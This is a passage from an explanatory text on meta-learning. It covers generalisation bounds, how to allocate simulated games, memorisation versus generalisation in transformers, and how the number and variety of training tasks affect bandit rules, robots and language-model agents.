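The conference paper by Maes and colleagues plots the progress of the 16-weight search, with one plot for games of 100 plays and another for games of 1,000. After each of the 100 rounds, the plots show the lowest regret so far on the 100 training problems and the same rule's regret on the 10,000 test problems. The search never used the test scores.

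In both plots the learned rule does slightly better on the training problems than on the fresh ones. For games of 100 plays, the gap is a fraction of a coin, since the vertical axis runs only from 1.6 to 2.6 coins. Maes and colleagues say such a gap is common in machine learning and that more training problems would reduce it. The gap was too small to cancel the benefit of learning, since even the first round's best rule beat UCB1-Tuned on fresh problems in games of this length.

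In their conclusions, they report finding that something like the overfitting of supervised learning could occur when the candidate set is too large, but they give no figures. They suggest looking into regularisation, which means penalising complex rules or otherwise restraining the search. The 81-weight rules had lower regret on fresh problems than the 16-weight rules at 100 and 1,000 plays, so the harm must require either more than 81 weights or fewer training problems. The problem is more serious for neural networks with enough capacity to memorise their training problems.

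### The winner is partly the luckiest

Suppose that M candidates are equally good and that the search picks the one with the lowest training regret. Let σ be the standard deviation of a candidate's score from one problem to the next. Its average over N problems then has a standard deviation of σ/√N. If the errors are normal and independent between candidates, the winner's training regret is too low by about

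σ·√(2 ln M) / √N.

For the 99,020 formulas and 100 training problems, this approximation gives 0.48σ, slightly above the exact expectation of about 0.44σ. If σ is 2 coins, the winning formula looks almost one coin better than it is, which is a lot for rules that lose about two coins per game. Quadrupling the number of problems halves this overestimate. The number of candidates matters much less, because the overestimate grows only with the square root of its logarithm.

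The errors of real candidates are less independent, which reduces the optimism. All the formulas are tested on the same training problems, and many of them lead to nearly the same choices. If a sample contains unusually easy problems, nearly every score improves, which doesn't help one formula beat another. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the optimism due to selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 reduces this optimism from 0.48σ to 0.15σ.

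Most formulas also perform too badly to win by luck. About fifty formulas beat all the older rules at horizon 100, and if only those fifty had a realistic chance of winning, the calculation would give 0.28σ even if the errors were independent.

When all the candidates are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest training score makes the designer too optimistic but does not make the chosen rule worse. The choice does harm when a worse candidate scores higher than a better one by luck. Hutter and colleagues call it "overconfidence" when the training score is better than the score on fresh problems, and "overtuning" when the score on fresh problems gets worse as the search considers more candidates.

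They measured both for three solvers, two for Boolean satisfiability and the commercial optimisation program CPLEX. Each solver has between 26 and 63 adjustable parameters, and they paired each one with two collections of problems. For every pairing they ran 1,000 designs, the default settings and 999 random ones, on every problem. With the resulting table of running times, they could repeat the selection as often as they liked. In each repetition they set aside half the problems for testing, drew a small training set from the rest, and picked the design that was fastest on it. They averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

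With ten training problems, the three pairings with the largest gaps all showed clear overconfidence, and two of them also showed overtuning. In these pairings the ranking of the designs varied a lot from problem to problem, so a design could do best on the ten training problems and be mediocre on the others. Where the rankings were more stable, ten problems were often enough to choose a good design.

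The most extreme case was CPLEX on a mixed collection of 140 problems, including warehouse location and the scheduling of aircraft landings. Over the whole collection, the best random design had an average penalised running time of 54 seconds, compared with 74 for the default. (A run that hit the time limit counted as ten times the limit.) Yet of all 1,000 designs, the one that did best on 70 training problems did slightly worse than the default on the other 70, so half the collection was not enough to identify a better design.

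### A guarantee for a finite candidate set

The selection formula describes average optimism under assumptions about the errors. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that needs only independent problems and scores within a known range. Take a rule's expected regret as its score on each problem. In a game of 100 plays, this lies between 0 and 100. Let B be the width of the range. For one candidate chosen before anyone draws the sample,

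P( |Ĵ − J| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²/B²).

The probability that at least one of M candidates misses its true average by this much is at most M times as large. Setting 2M·exp(−2Nε²/B²) equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for ε gives

ε = B·√( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the training scores of all M candidates are then within ε of their true averages. This includes the winner, whichever candidate that is. Call the candidate with the lowest training score e. On this event,

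J(e) ≤ Ĵ(e) + ε ≤ Ĵ(c) + ε ≤ J(c) + 2ε,

so a perfect search returns a rule at most 2ε worse than the best candidate.

For 99,020 formulas, 100 problems and 95% confidence, ε is 0.276 of the range, or 27.6 coins. The measured regrets are near 2 coins, and choosing at random on every play gives an average regret of only 16.7. The guarantee therefore can't rule out that the winning formula is worse than random play. Reducing ε to 0.01 of the range, or one coin, takes about 76,000 problems, and one coin is still about half the regret of a good rule.

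The bound is loose mainly because it uses only the range of the scores. It has to allow for the largest possible standard deviation, 50 coins, although the scores of good rules vary by only a few coins. Bernstein's inequality also uses the standard deviation. If this were 2 coins for every candidate, the bound would fall from 27.6 coins to about 10, most of which would still come from the range.

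Adding up M failure probabilities further overestimates the number of problems needed. The sum counts each formula's failure separately, although similar formulas fail together, and it requires accurate scores even for terrible formulas. The effect is smaller than it seems because M appears inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.01, doubling the number of formulas adds only about 3,500 problems to the 76,000.

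Such a bound still shows how the required number of problems grows with the accuracy and the size of the set of candidates. A final test gives a much more precise estimate of one finished rule's performance, because only one candidate is left and the spread of its results can be measured.

### How to spend a budget of simulated games

A designer who can afford 10,000 games per candidate could play 100 problems 100 times each or 10,000 problems once each. Let σ_b be the standard deviation, between problems, of a rule's expected regret, and σ_w the typical standard deviation between repeated games on the same problem. With N problems and m games on each, the variance of the average score is

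σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N·m).

The product N·m is the total number of games, so the second term is constant for a fixed budget. The first term depends only on the number of problems, so the best plan is to use as many problems as possible and play each one once.

Suppose both standard deviations are 2 coins:

| Problems | Games on each | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
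| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.028 |

To reach a standard error of 0.028 with 100 games per problem, the designer would need 5,050 problems and 505,000 games in total.

Hutter and colleagues follow this rule and score each design with one run per problem. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) credits Birattari with showing that this allocation estimates average performance most accurately. Maes and colleagues describe their general method with one game per training problem, but their experiments used 100 problems with 100 games each. The same computing time would have covered 10,000 different problems per candidate. For the curves of the 16-weight search, they played each test problem once to save time and called the result a rough evaluation. With the spreads assumed here, the standard error of that evaluation would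 be 0.028 coins.

There are two good reasons to repeat a problem. One is that a new problem may be expensive, for example when someone has to build it or collect real data for it. If a new problem costs as much as k games, the most precise use of the money is about

m = (σ_w/σ_b)·√k

games per problem. With equal spreads and a problem that costs as much as 100 games, this is ten games on each.

The other reason to play many games per problem is to learn about individual problems. With one game per problem, nobody can tell whether a rule lost because it is bad at that problem or because of bad luck. To calculate the percentage of problems won, Maes and colleagues have to estimate the expected regret on each problem. They play 100 games per test problem, which reduces the error of that estimate from 2 coins to 0.2, under the same assumed spreads.

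Two rules should be compared on the same final problems. In the 10,000 × 100 test, each rule's average has a standard error of 0.020 coins. If the rules played separate sets of problems, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.028 coins, which is too large to detect the 0.02-coin difference between the 16-weight and 81-weight rules. If they play the same problems and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.009 coins.

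The time budget for a search also has to be divided among many candidates. Hutter and colleagues found that the best balance between trying more candidates and testing each on more problems depended on the solver, the problems and the total time available. For one of the satisfiability solvers on hardware-checking problems, a single training problem worked best when the search had less than 3,000 seconds, because it left time to try more candidates. Ten problems worked best from then up to about 70,000 seconds, and a larger set worked best after that. For CPLEX on auction problems, a single training problem gave very poor results at every time budget.

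Cutting runs short also saves time, but it can favour candidates that merely start well. On the auction problems, time limits of 0.5 and 0.05 seconds, instead of the full five, led to designs worse than the default. Most of the other pairings did better with shorter limits, so it makes sense to test a shorter limit before relying on it.

### Infinite sets that behave like finite ones

The guarantee for M candidates does not cover a rule with an adjustable constant, because the constant can take infinitely many values. But most small changes to the constant in UCB1 have no effect on play. In the earlier example, the left machine has paid on 24 of 40 plays and the right one on 3 of 10. UCB1 plays the left machine for every constant C below 0.92 and the right one for every C above it.

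Sharma and Suggala (2025), in *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits*, turn this observation into a bound. They fix the random pay-outs in advance, as if each machine carried a list of its future results. The regret on that problem is then a step function of the constant: it stays the same until some choice in the game changes, and then jumps. If Q is the average number of steps, the number of training problems needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to

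(H/ε)²·( ln Q + ln(1/δ) ),

where H is the largest possible loss. The logarithm of the number of steps takes the place of ln M. For win-or-lose machines, ln Q grows no faster than the logarithm of the horizon, however many machines there are. With arbitrary pay-outs it can also grow in proportion to the number of machines. Richer rules cost more. For LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses a description of the situation, the bound on ln Q grows in proportion to the horizon itself.

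The step function also allows an exact search. Sharma and Suggala's algorithm finds the points at which a choice changes and tests one constant from each interval between them. Unlike a search over a grid of constants, it can't miss a better constant, so there is no loss from imperfect search.

Their theorem requires only one draw of the pay-outs per problem, in line with the advice to play many problems once. This is easy in a simulator, but past records may lack the pay-outs needed to replay a game under another constant. Sharma and Suggala therefore distinguish the number of problems from the amount of data on each. It is enough to play every machine T times on every past problem, where T is the horizon. It is also enough to run the rule once for each interval of constants, which is useful when there are many machines.

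They also prove that no method can choose the constant nearly optimally on every problem, even in very long games. Their proof uses machines whose pay-outs follow a bell curve with unknown variance. Experience with similar problems can still help on average.

### Charging for information instead of counting candidates

Neural networks can behave in too many ways for a bound based on counting behaviours to be useful. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the count with a measure of how far the search moves from its starting point. Before drawing any training problems, the designer fixes a reference distribution P over candidate rules. The search returns another distribution Q, and the computer draws a rule from Q when the system is used.

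Rezazadeh (2022), in *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning*, restates a classic bound by McAllester from 1999 for ordinary learning from examples. With whole problems in place of the examples, and scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average J under Q ≤ average Ĵ under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1)) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over rules drawn from Q. It is zero if the search leaves P unchanged. If P gives equal probability to M rules and Q picks one of them, the divergence is ln M, which gives the bound for a finite set with slightly different constants.

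The divergence, and with it the bound, is smaller when a rule's weights need not be exact. Suppose P gives each of 16 weights a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as at the start of the cross-entropy search. If the search moves every mean by 1 and narrows every curve to a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 36.9, and with 100 problems the bound allows an error of 47 coins on the 100-coin range. If the curves narrow only to 0.5, the divergence is 13.1 and the bound allows an error of 32 coins. Both errors are still too large for the bound to be useful in practice, as was the case with the finite-set bound.

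The allowance shrinks with more problems, and a designer can also minimise it directly. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) treat each environment a robot might face as one example in a supervised-learning problem, so the PAC-Bayes theorems apply to control. Their search minimises the upper bound on the expected cost in new environments instead of the training cost alone. They applied the method in simulation to obstacle avoidance and to neural networks for grasping, and on hardware to a small drone flying through different obstacle courses. The designer gets a guarantee along with the policy, provided that the new environments come from the same distribution as the examples.

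Information theory gives a similar result for the average gap. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, prove that it is at most

√( 2σ²·I / N ),

where I is the mutual information between the training problems and what the search returns. It measures how much someone could learn about the training problems from the returned rule. A rule chosen without looking at the sample has I = 0 and no average gap. A choice among M candidates can carry at most ln M units of information, which gives σ·√(2 ln M)/√N. This is the same expression as for the luckiest of M candidates, but it now holds as an upper limit however the candidates are related.

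In the theorem, σ has a slightly stricter meaning, since it must also control how often extreme scores occur. If only the 100-coin range is known, σ may be as large as 50, and the limit for the 99,020 formulas is 24 coins. The mutual information is also hard to calculate because it depends on the distribution of problems and on every detail of the search. Jose and Simeone therefore offer their bounds as a guide to how many problems and examples are needed, and note that methods built for a specific kind of learner often give tighter bounds.

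### When error inside each problem counts separately

The number of problems N is the only sample size in that formula. Some meta-learners need a second one, depending on whether the designer scores a rule on the same data it has just learned from.

Suppose each problem has m labelled examples, from which the inner loop fits a classifier. If the designer holds some examples back for scoring, the score is a fair estimate for that problem, and only the finite number of problems causes a gap. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning splits its data this way. Other methods, such as Reptile, use all m examples for both fitting and scoring. The classifier then looks too good on every problem, and drawing more problems doesn't correct this. For such methods, Jose and Simeone add a second term, which shrinks as m grows and depends on how much information the fitted classifier carries about its examples.

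Rezazadeh makes the same division into an environment-level gap and a task-level gap, and derives a PAC-Bayes bound that, ignoring other factors, shrinks like √(1/N + 1/m). With ten examples per problem, increasing the number of problems from 100 to 10,000 lowers this quantity only from 0.33 to 0.32. The designer would do better to collect more examples for each problem or hold some back.

A bandit rule doesn't have this difficulty. The pay-outs count towards its score and also guide its later choices, but each choice of machine uses only earlier pay-outs. Each pay-out is therefore a fair test of the choice that produced it, and one simulated game gives an unbiased score for the rule on that problem.

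### How many simulated problems an estimator needs

General bounds rarely give the number of problems a particular network needs. Li and Yang give growth rates for that number in statistical estimation. Each training problem is a simulated data set of n observations, together with the hidden parameters that generated it. The network learns to estimate the parameters from the data. The benchmark is the *maximum likelihood estimator*, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable and is hard to beat on large data sets.

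Their theorem bounds the average squared distance between the network's estimate and this benchmark. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

W/N + a² + 1/n² + s,

where W is the number of weights and N the number of training problems. The other terms are the network's approximation error a, the difference between the Bayesian answer and the benchmark, and the amount s by which training misses the lowest possible training loss. So the bound separates the finite sample, the limits of the candidate set and the imperfect search, much like the telescoping sum, and adds a term because the benchmark is not the Bayes-optimal rule.

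The benchmark's own squared error shrinks like 1/n. To match it on large data sets, the network needs every term in the bound to shrink faster than that. The difference between the Bayesian answer and the benchmark already does so. For the rest, it is enough if N grows like

n^(1 + κ/2), with κ = (d + q)/r,

times a power of ln n. Here d is the number of unknown parameters, q the number of measurements in each observation, and r describes how smooth the statistical model is. With d = q = 1 and r = 2, the number of training problems grows like n^1.5. For *analytic* models, an especially smooth kind, it grows like n·(ln n)^(d + q + 5), which Li and Yang call nearly linear.

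The logarithms matter in practice. With d = q = 1 the power is 7, and at n = 1,000 the factor (ln n)⁷ is about 750,000. Doubling the data set to 2,000 observations multiplies the number of problems by nearly four instead of two. The theorem also leaves the constants unspecified, so it describes growth, but a designer can't use it to calculate how many problems to simulate.

Polynomial growth is still a considerable improvement, because a general-purpose network that reads the whole data set as one long input may need a number of problems that grows exponentially with n. Li and Yang avoid this by building the structure of the task into their design, which applies the same small network to every observation, averages the results, and uses the average to refine its estimate in repeated passes. The order of the observations therefore doesn't matter, and the number of weights doesn't have to grow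 with every added observation. For choosing between a fixed number of analytic models, the required number of problems grows only like √n times a power of ln n.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The observations are independent and bounded, and the assumed statistical model is correct.
- The log-probability of an observation varies smoothly with the parameters, and different parameters give different averages of some known, bounded function of the data.
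- The prior density is smooth and falls to zero before the edge of the permitted range. A uniform prior fails this condition because its density jumps at both ends.
- Training comes close enough to the lowest training loss, which nobody can normally verify for a neural network.

The guarantee for the trained network also holds on average over the prior, so the errors may be larger for parameter values that the sampler rarely draws. The result doesn't carry over directly to bandit rules, because it concerns estimation, where the data don't depend on what the network does.

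The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Li and Yang trained networks with 10,000 to 100,000 weights for linear and logistic regression with five coefficients. (Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome.) On logistic problems with 250 observations, the largest network's squared error was about 32% below that of maximum likelihood, probably because the network had learned from the prior which coefficients were likely, and this helps most when data are scarce. With more observations, the advantage disappeared, and eventually the network did worse. Maximum likelihood keeps improving as observations are added, but the network's learning error limits its accuracy unless the network and the training set grow too.

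Adding training problems brought the network closer to maximum likelihood in logistic regression, partly because each pass through a larger set involves more weight updates. When Li and Yang held the number of updates fixed, the extra problems helped much less.

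## How many training problems are needed, and how varied

A short formula chosen on too few training problems usually ends up slightly wrong. A large neural network can do much worse because it has room to memorise the training problems, so it can score almost perfectly on them and still fail on nearly all others.

### Recognising the problem and replaying the answer

Suppose a gambler with 100 coins faces 100 machines, of which one always pays and the others never do. In each game, the good machine is equally likely to be any of the 100. The designer draws ten training games, each with a different good machine. The best rule for these ten games is to try only those ten machines until one pays, then stay with it. This loses an average of 4.5 coins per game. Working through all 100 machines in order would typically lose about 50, so the search selects the first rule by a wide margin.

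In nine out of ten fresh games, the good machine is not on the list. After ten failures, the history is one that never occurred in training, so the training score does not depend on what the rule does next. If the rule keeps trying the same ten machines, it loses all 100 coins. Its average regret over all fresh games is then 90 coins, compared with 49.5 for trying the machines in order. More training games help only when they add new machines to the list, and seeing all 100 takes about 519 random draws on average.

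Index rules can't fail in this way, because they score every machine with the same formula, whatever its number. A network that receives the machine's number as an input can learn to prefer machine 37 because of its number.

The memorising rule is nevertheless Bayes-optimal for the distribution it was trained on, in which each of the ten games has probability one tenth and every other game has probability zero. A well-trained network comes close to the Bayes-optimal rule for whatever problems its sampler produces, so it should memorise a fixed list if the designer keeps reusing one.

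Memorising the training problems does less harm when they cover the possible problems well. With two machines and pay-out rates drawn uniformly, 100 random pairs of rates cover the possibilities fairly well, so a rule that assumes the current game is one of those pairs is seldom far wrong. But with ten possible rates per machine, the number of combinations rises from 100 for two machines to ten billion for ten, so pure memorising quickly stops working as problems get more complex.

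### An experiment with two reference answers

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied when networks memorise in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used prediction problems for which they could calculate both the memorising answer and the general one. Each problem has eight hidden weights, w. Each example has eight random numbers, x, and a target, y, equal to the weighted sum w·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A transformer reads up to 16 examples from one problem and predicts each target from the examples before it. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to the problem without changing its own weights.

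The researchers drew the hidden weights for M problems from a bell-curve distribution and trained the network only on those problems, with M as large as about a million. They generated new examples and noise for every training sequence, so the network could memorise the hidden weights but not individual examples. In the main runs, it trained on 128 million sequences regardless of M. The test problems had new hidden weights drawn from the same distribution.

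The best predictor for the training list compares the examples so far with every problem on it:

estimate of w = Σ pᵢ·wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of the i-th listed problem on the examples so far. A listed problem whose total is 3 higher than another's gets about 1/400 of the other's weight, so this estimator, called the memoriser, usually needs only a few examples to identify the right problem.

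The best predictor for the whole bell curve is *ridge regression*, which chooses the w that minimises

Σ (y − w·x)² + σ²·|w|².

The first term rewards fitting the examples, and the second pulls the estimate towards zero. Nothing in the formula refers to the training list.

With up to about 64 training problems, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, predicting well on the training problems and badly on new ones. With more problems, its predictions gradually moved closer to those of ridge regression, much faster than the memoriser's do as its list of problems grows.

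Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per problem without adding problems. The extra sequences made the main network more like the memoriser when the number of problems was below a threshold, and more like ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 problems for the main network, and near 2,900 for a smaller network with half as many layers and half the width.

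Adding data can therefore make a network worse on new problems if the data come from too few training problems. A designer who sees only the training score won't notice, because that score improves.

### Generalising by missing the training optimum

The memoriser has the lowest possible average error on a training list of any length, even above the threshold, where the transformer predicts like ridge regression. So a network that generalises from a finite list has not reached the optimum of its training objective. Imperfect search counted as a loss when the shortfall was split into four parts, but here it helps, because the optimum for the list is the wrong rule for fresh problems.

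One possible explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to store thousands of problems precisely. Raventós and colleagues tested a version of this idea by replacing each point on the memoriser's list with a small cloud of nearby problems, choosing the cloud size that gave the best results on new problems. The transformer still did better than this altered memoriser, so it was doing more than remembering the list imprecisely.

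Another explanation is that the network learns the general method faster than it learns the list. In the smaller network, with lists well below the threshold, predictions moved towards ridge regression early in training and then away from it. The turning point came later for longer lists, at a time roughly proportional to M^0.47, so making the list four times as long about doubled the time. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer on a different artificial task. They conclude that the change results from the relative speeds at which two parts of the network learn, and not from limited capacity. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows the same pattern over time: with few problems the error on new ones rises during training, and with many it falls throughout.

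If memorising is merely slower, enough training might eventually produce it with any list. Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller network for four times as long, and the threshold did not change. This is evidence against a simple delay, but only up to two million training steps. They also found that making the smaller network deeper or wider raised its threshold, though widening the main network did not. Larger networks may simply memorise faster, which would fit both sets of results.

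The change is well established for prediction. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it consistently in several settings, including regression and balls drawn from urns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the total at 1.2 million sequences and increased the number of distinct problems from 24 to 192, which left fewer sequences for each. Both kinds of learner in the study improved on new problems. The learner with fixed features became less accurate on the training problems, while the one that could adapt its features lost little accuracy on them.

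### What the theory explains

Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 problems when each problem had 8, 16 and 32 hidden weights respectively, or about 2,000 problems per hidden weight. A memoriser would need a list that grows exponentially with the number of hidden weights.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived linear growth mathematically for a simplified transformer layer. Let d be the number of hidden weights and k the number of distinct training problems. In the limit of large d, with long example sequences and plenty of training data, the error on new problems exceeds the error on the training problems by

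(1 − k/d)·(1 + c·ρ/(1 + ρ)) if k is below d, and by 0 if k is above d.

Here ρ is the noise variance, and c depends on the amount of training data relative to the sequence length. With little noise, the gap is close to 1 − k/d. For example, 40 lists of hidden weights can span at most 40 of 100 directions, so on average 60% of the squared length of a new list lies in directions that no training problem contained.

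The theory puts the threshold at one problem per hidden weight, not 2,000. The simplified layer applies one fixed matrix to a summary of the examples, so it cannot compare them with every listed problem, as the memoriser does. It can only learn which directions the problems take. The theory therefore explains why the required number can grow in proportion to d, but not how many problems a full transformer needs. Some of the derivation is heuristic, although simulations agree closely with the formulas.

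The number of training sequences has a separate effect. The layer has about d² adjustable weights, and without regularisation its error peaks when the number of sequences is also about d². With 100 hidden weights (d = 100), the error peaks near 10,000 sequences and falls again as more are added. A report that a network was trained on "10,000 examples" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of distinct problems they came from.

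### Problems of the right kind

In these experiments the training and test problems came from the same bell curve, which varied equally in every direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the theory to training and test problems that vary in different ways. The error on test problems becomes

error = A + (1/d)·tr(C·K).

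C, the covariance matrix of the test problems, describes how much they vary in each direction. K depends on the training problems and is largest in the directions where they varied least. The trace, tr, adds up the products of C and K, so the error is high when the test problems vary mostly in directions that were rare in training. A depends on the test problems only through their overall size.

When the training and test problems vary in similar ways, this error falls as the number of distinct training problems grows. When the match is poor, the error can fall and then rise as more are added, or rise from the start.

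Letey and colleagues checked the measure on a two-layer transformer, which is very different from the simplified layer in the theory. They trained it on one distribution and tested it on many others. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors. Two simpler measures of mismatch reached 0.98 and 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from comparing the two distributions direction by direction, and the theory's corrections for finite data add little.

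With few training problems, the theory predicts lower error from a training set somewhat more concentrated in the main directions than from one that matches the test problems exactly. The network then learns the most important directions well instead of learning all of them poorly. Too much concentration raises the error, and the advantage shrinks as the number of training problems grows.

These results require us to distinguish between the number of training problems, their variety, and their closeness to the problems the rule will face in use. A designer who trains a rule on 10,000 pairs of machines with pay-out rates between 0.45 and 0.55 has many problems with little variety, and none close to a casino whose machines pay out on one play in fifty. General statistical bounds assume that training and test problems come from the same distribution, so they don't account for closeness.

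*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied number and variety independently. The hidden weights lay on part of a sphere, and an angle from 15° to 180° determined how much of it the training problems could cover. For each angle, the number of problems ranged from 4 to 2,048. Across 480 trained transformers there were three outcomes:

- With too few problems, the networks failed on new problems both inside and outside the training region.
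- With many problems from a narrow region, they succeeded inside it and failed outside.
- With many problems from a wide region, they succeeded in both.

The change from the second outcome to the third came at about 120°. Adding layers or hidden weights did not move that angle much. So in this family of problems, adding more training problems from a narrow region does not make up for its narrowness, at least up to 2,048 problems.

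### Agents that act: early results and Banyan

For a network that acts, each training problem is often an environment, such as a maze or a game level, and memorising means storing routes or sequences of moves. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) measured how the gap between training and validation performance depends on the number of training problems. Its tests included bandits with 5 and 20 machines. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023), performance on five unseen tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon puzzles, rose as the number of training tasks increased from one to eight, then levelled off.

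The most controlled recent experiment uses Banyan, a grid world introduced in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026). An agent must produce a goal object by collecting other objects and transforming or combining them in the right order. It sees the grid and the goal but not the recipe for making the goal object. Each problem has a layout, a recipe structure and a set of objects used in the recipe, and the researchers can vary any one while holding the other two fixed.

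In the first experiment, agents trained on one set of problems and then moved to new ones: 10,000 unseen layouts, 10,000 unseen sets of objects or 256 unseen recipe structures. With little variety in the first set, success fell sharply when the problems changed. With more variety of the same kind, agents started the new set at nearly the level they had reached on the old one. The result held for two standard learning algorithms but was weaker in a second domain with continuous movement, where the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points with one set of objects to about 50 points with 1,000.

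The kind of variety mattered too. Later training improved the agents' performance on the first set only when the recipe structures varied. An agent that has learned the steps of one recipe can apply them in a new layout or to new objects, but a new recipe structure requires a new order of steps.

Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets in a row. Each set combined n layouts with n recipe structures. With n = 16, success at the end of a set climbed from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With n = 256, it rose only from 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth. Success on the tenth set fell steadily as n increased beyond 16.

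At n = 256 the agents kept learning, but this did not help much with the current set. Their success on the first set, which they no longer practised, rose from 77% to 93% by the end of the sequence. Larger networks, a transformer memory and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the plateau. The same plateau appeared in Kinetix, a simulator with millions of generated physics puzzles. Most of these runs used only three random seeds, but the plateau is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in both domains.

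This drawback applies to agents whose weights keep changing. A designer who freezes the rule after meta-training gets the benefit shown in the first experiment and avoids the plateau. A designer who plans to continue meta-training on new kinds of problems can use too varied a set of problems early on.

### Robots: new scenes and new objects

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, asked how many tasks a robot must practise before it gets better at others. They started from π0.5, a large pre-trained robot policy that follows written instructions, and trained it to pick up objects in simulated homes. Each training set contained k objects in k scenes each, making k² tasks, and the sets ranged from 1 task to 144. They chose sets on which the original policy succeeded about 30% of the time, so differences in difficulty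 can't explain the results.

The researchers tested each trained policy on eight new scenes for every training object, and on six new objects in eight scenes each. Practising a single task made the robot worse at picking up new objects. With enough tasks, the best methods improved on the original policy by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points on new objects. These methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an action will turn out. Imitating the robot's own successful attempts generalised much less.

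The robot made 200 attempts at each task, so it also practised 144 times as much on the largest set as on the smallest. Korniak and colleagues report that more attempts per task added little, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

A further experiment varied scenes and objects separately. Adding training scenes for a single object helped the robot in new scenes but hardly at all with new objects, even with 16 of them. Adding objects, each in one scene, eventually helped with both. New objects require new grips, unlike new scenes, which mostly change what the robot sees.

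Similarity between the training and test tasks also mattered. For one critic-based method, success with forks and knives rose sharply when the training set grew to four tasks and included spatulas, which need a similar grip. For another such method, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and gained soap dispensers and salt shakers. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks differ much more from one another, training on more tasks reduced forgetting but did not produce the same improvement on new tasks.

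### Language-model agents

Developers now train language models in large collections of simulated software tools, such as databases, booking systems and search engines. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that the phrase "environment scaling" conflates three things: collecting more attempts in one benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules.

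*Agent-World* (2026) tested the widest range of training-set sizes, training models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four outside benchmarks (database work, web search, multi-step tool use and airline service) rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest improvements came between 10 and 500 environments, with smaller ones after that. The number and variety of environments grew together, as they did for the update rules learned from 57 and 103 games, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

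Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar results at a smaller scale in *EnvFactory*, where they trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments. Scores on a test of multi-step tool use rose with each increase. Xu and colleagues see diminishing returns because the second increase brought less improvement than the first, but it also added only ten environments rather than 25. For all three model sizes, their 85 environments also gave a higher average over four benchmarks than a rival system's 191. This suggests that quality can outweigh number, but the two systems build their environments and training data differently, and the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

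Two other studies isolate the effect of variety better. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 20,000 problems each. One model trained only on writing programs from examples. The other trained on 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 from each of three other types: predicting a program's input, predicting its output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The mixed training gave clearly better results on mathematics, which was not among either model's training problems. On programming problems, the mixed model was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little.

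Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, fixed the computing budget and varied the number of environment types that a model had to handle by sight. Performance went up and down as the number grew, drawing on a pool of 200. They then chose 30 environments that together required all 72 core abilities they had identified, overlapped little, and did not pull the model's weights in opposite directions during training. On environments held back for testing, this selection beat the whole pool:

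| Training environments | Smaller model, one turn | Smaller model, several turns | Larger model, one turn | Larger model, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Whole pool | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 drawn evenly from human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

(One-turn figures are success rates in per cent. Figures for several turns are normalised scores.)

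Because the budget was fixed, a model trained on the whole pool practised less in each environment, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been fully trained on some of them. Less practice per environment can't explain the difference between the last two rows, which have the same number of environments. When the researchers removed the check for conflicting weight changes, the smaller model's score over several turns fell from 12.2 to 6.8, below its score without training.

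*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in a single domain greatly improved agents' performance there, but often lowered their success in other domains.

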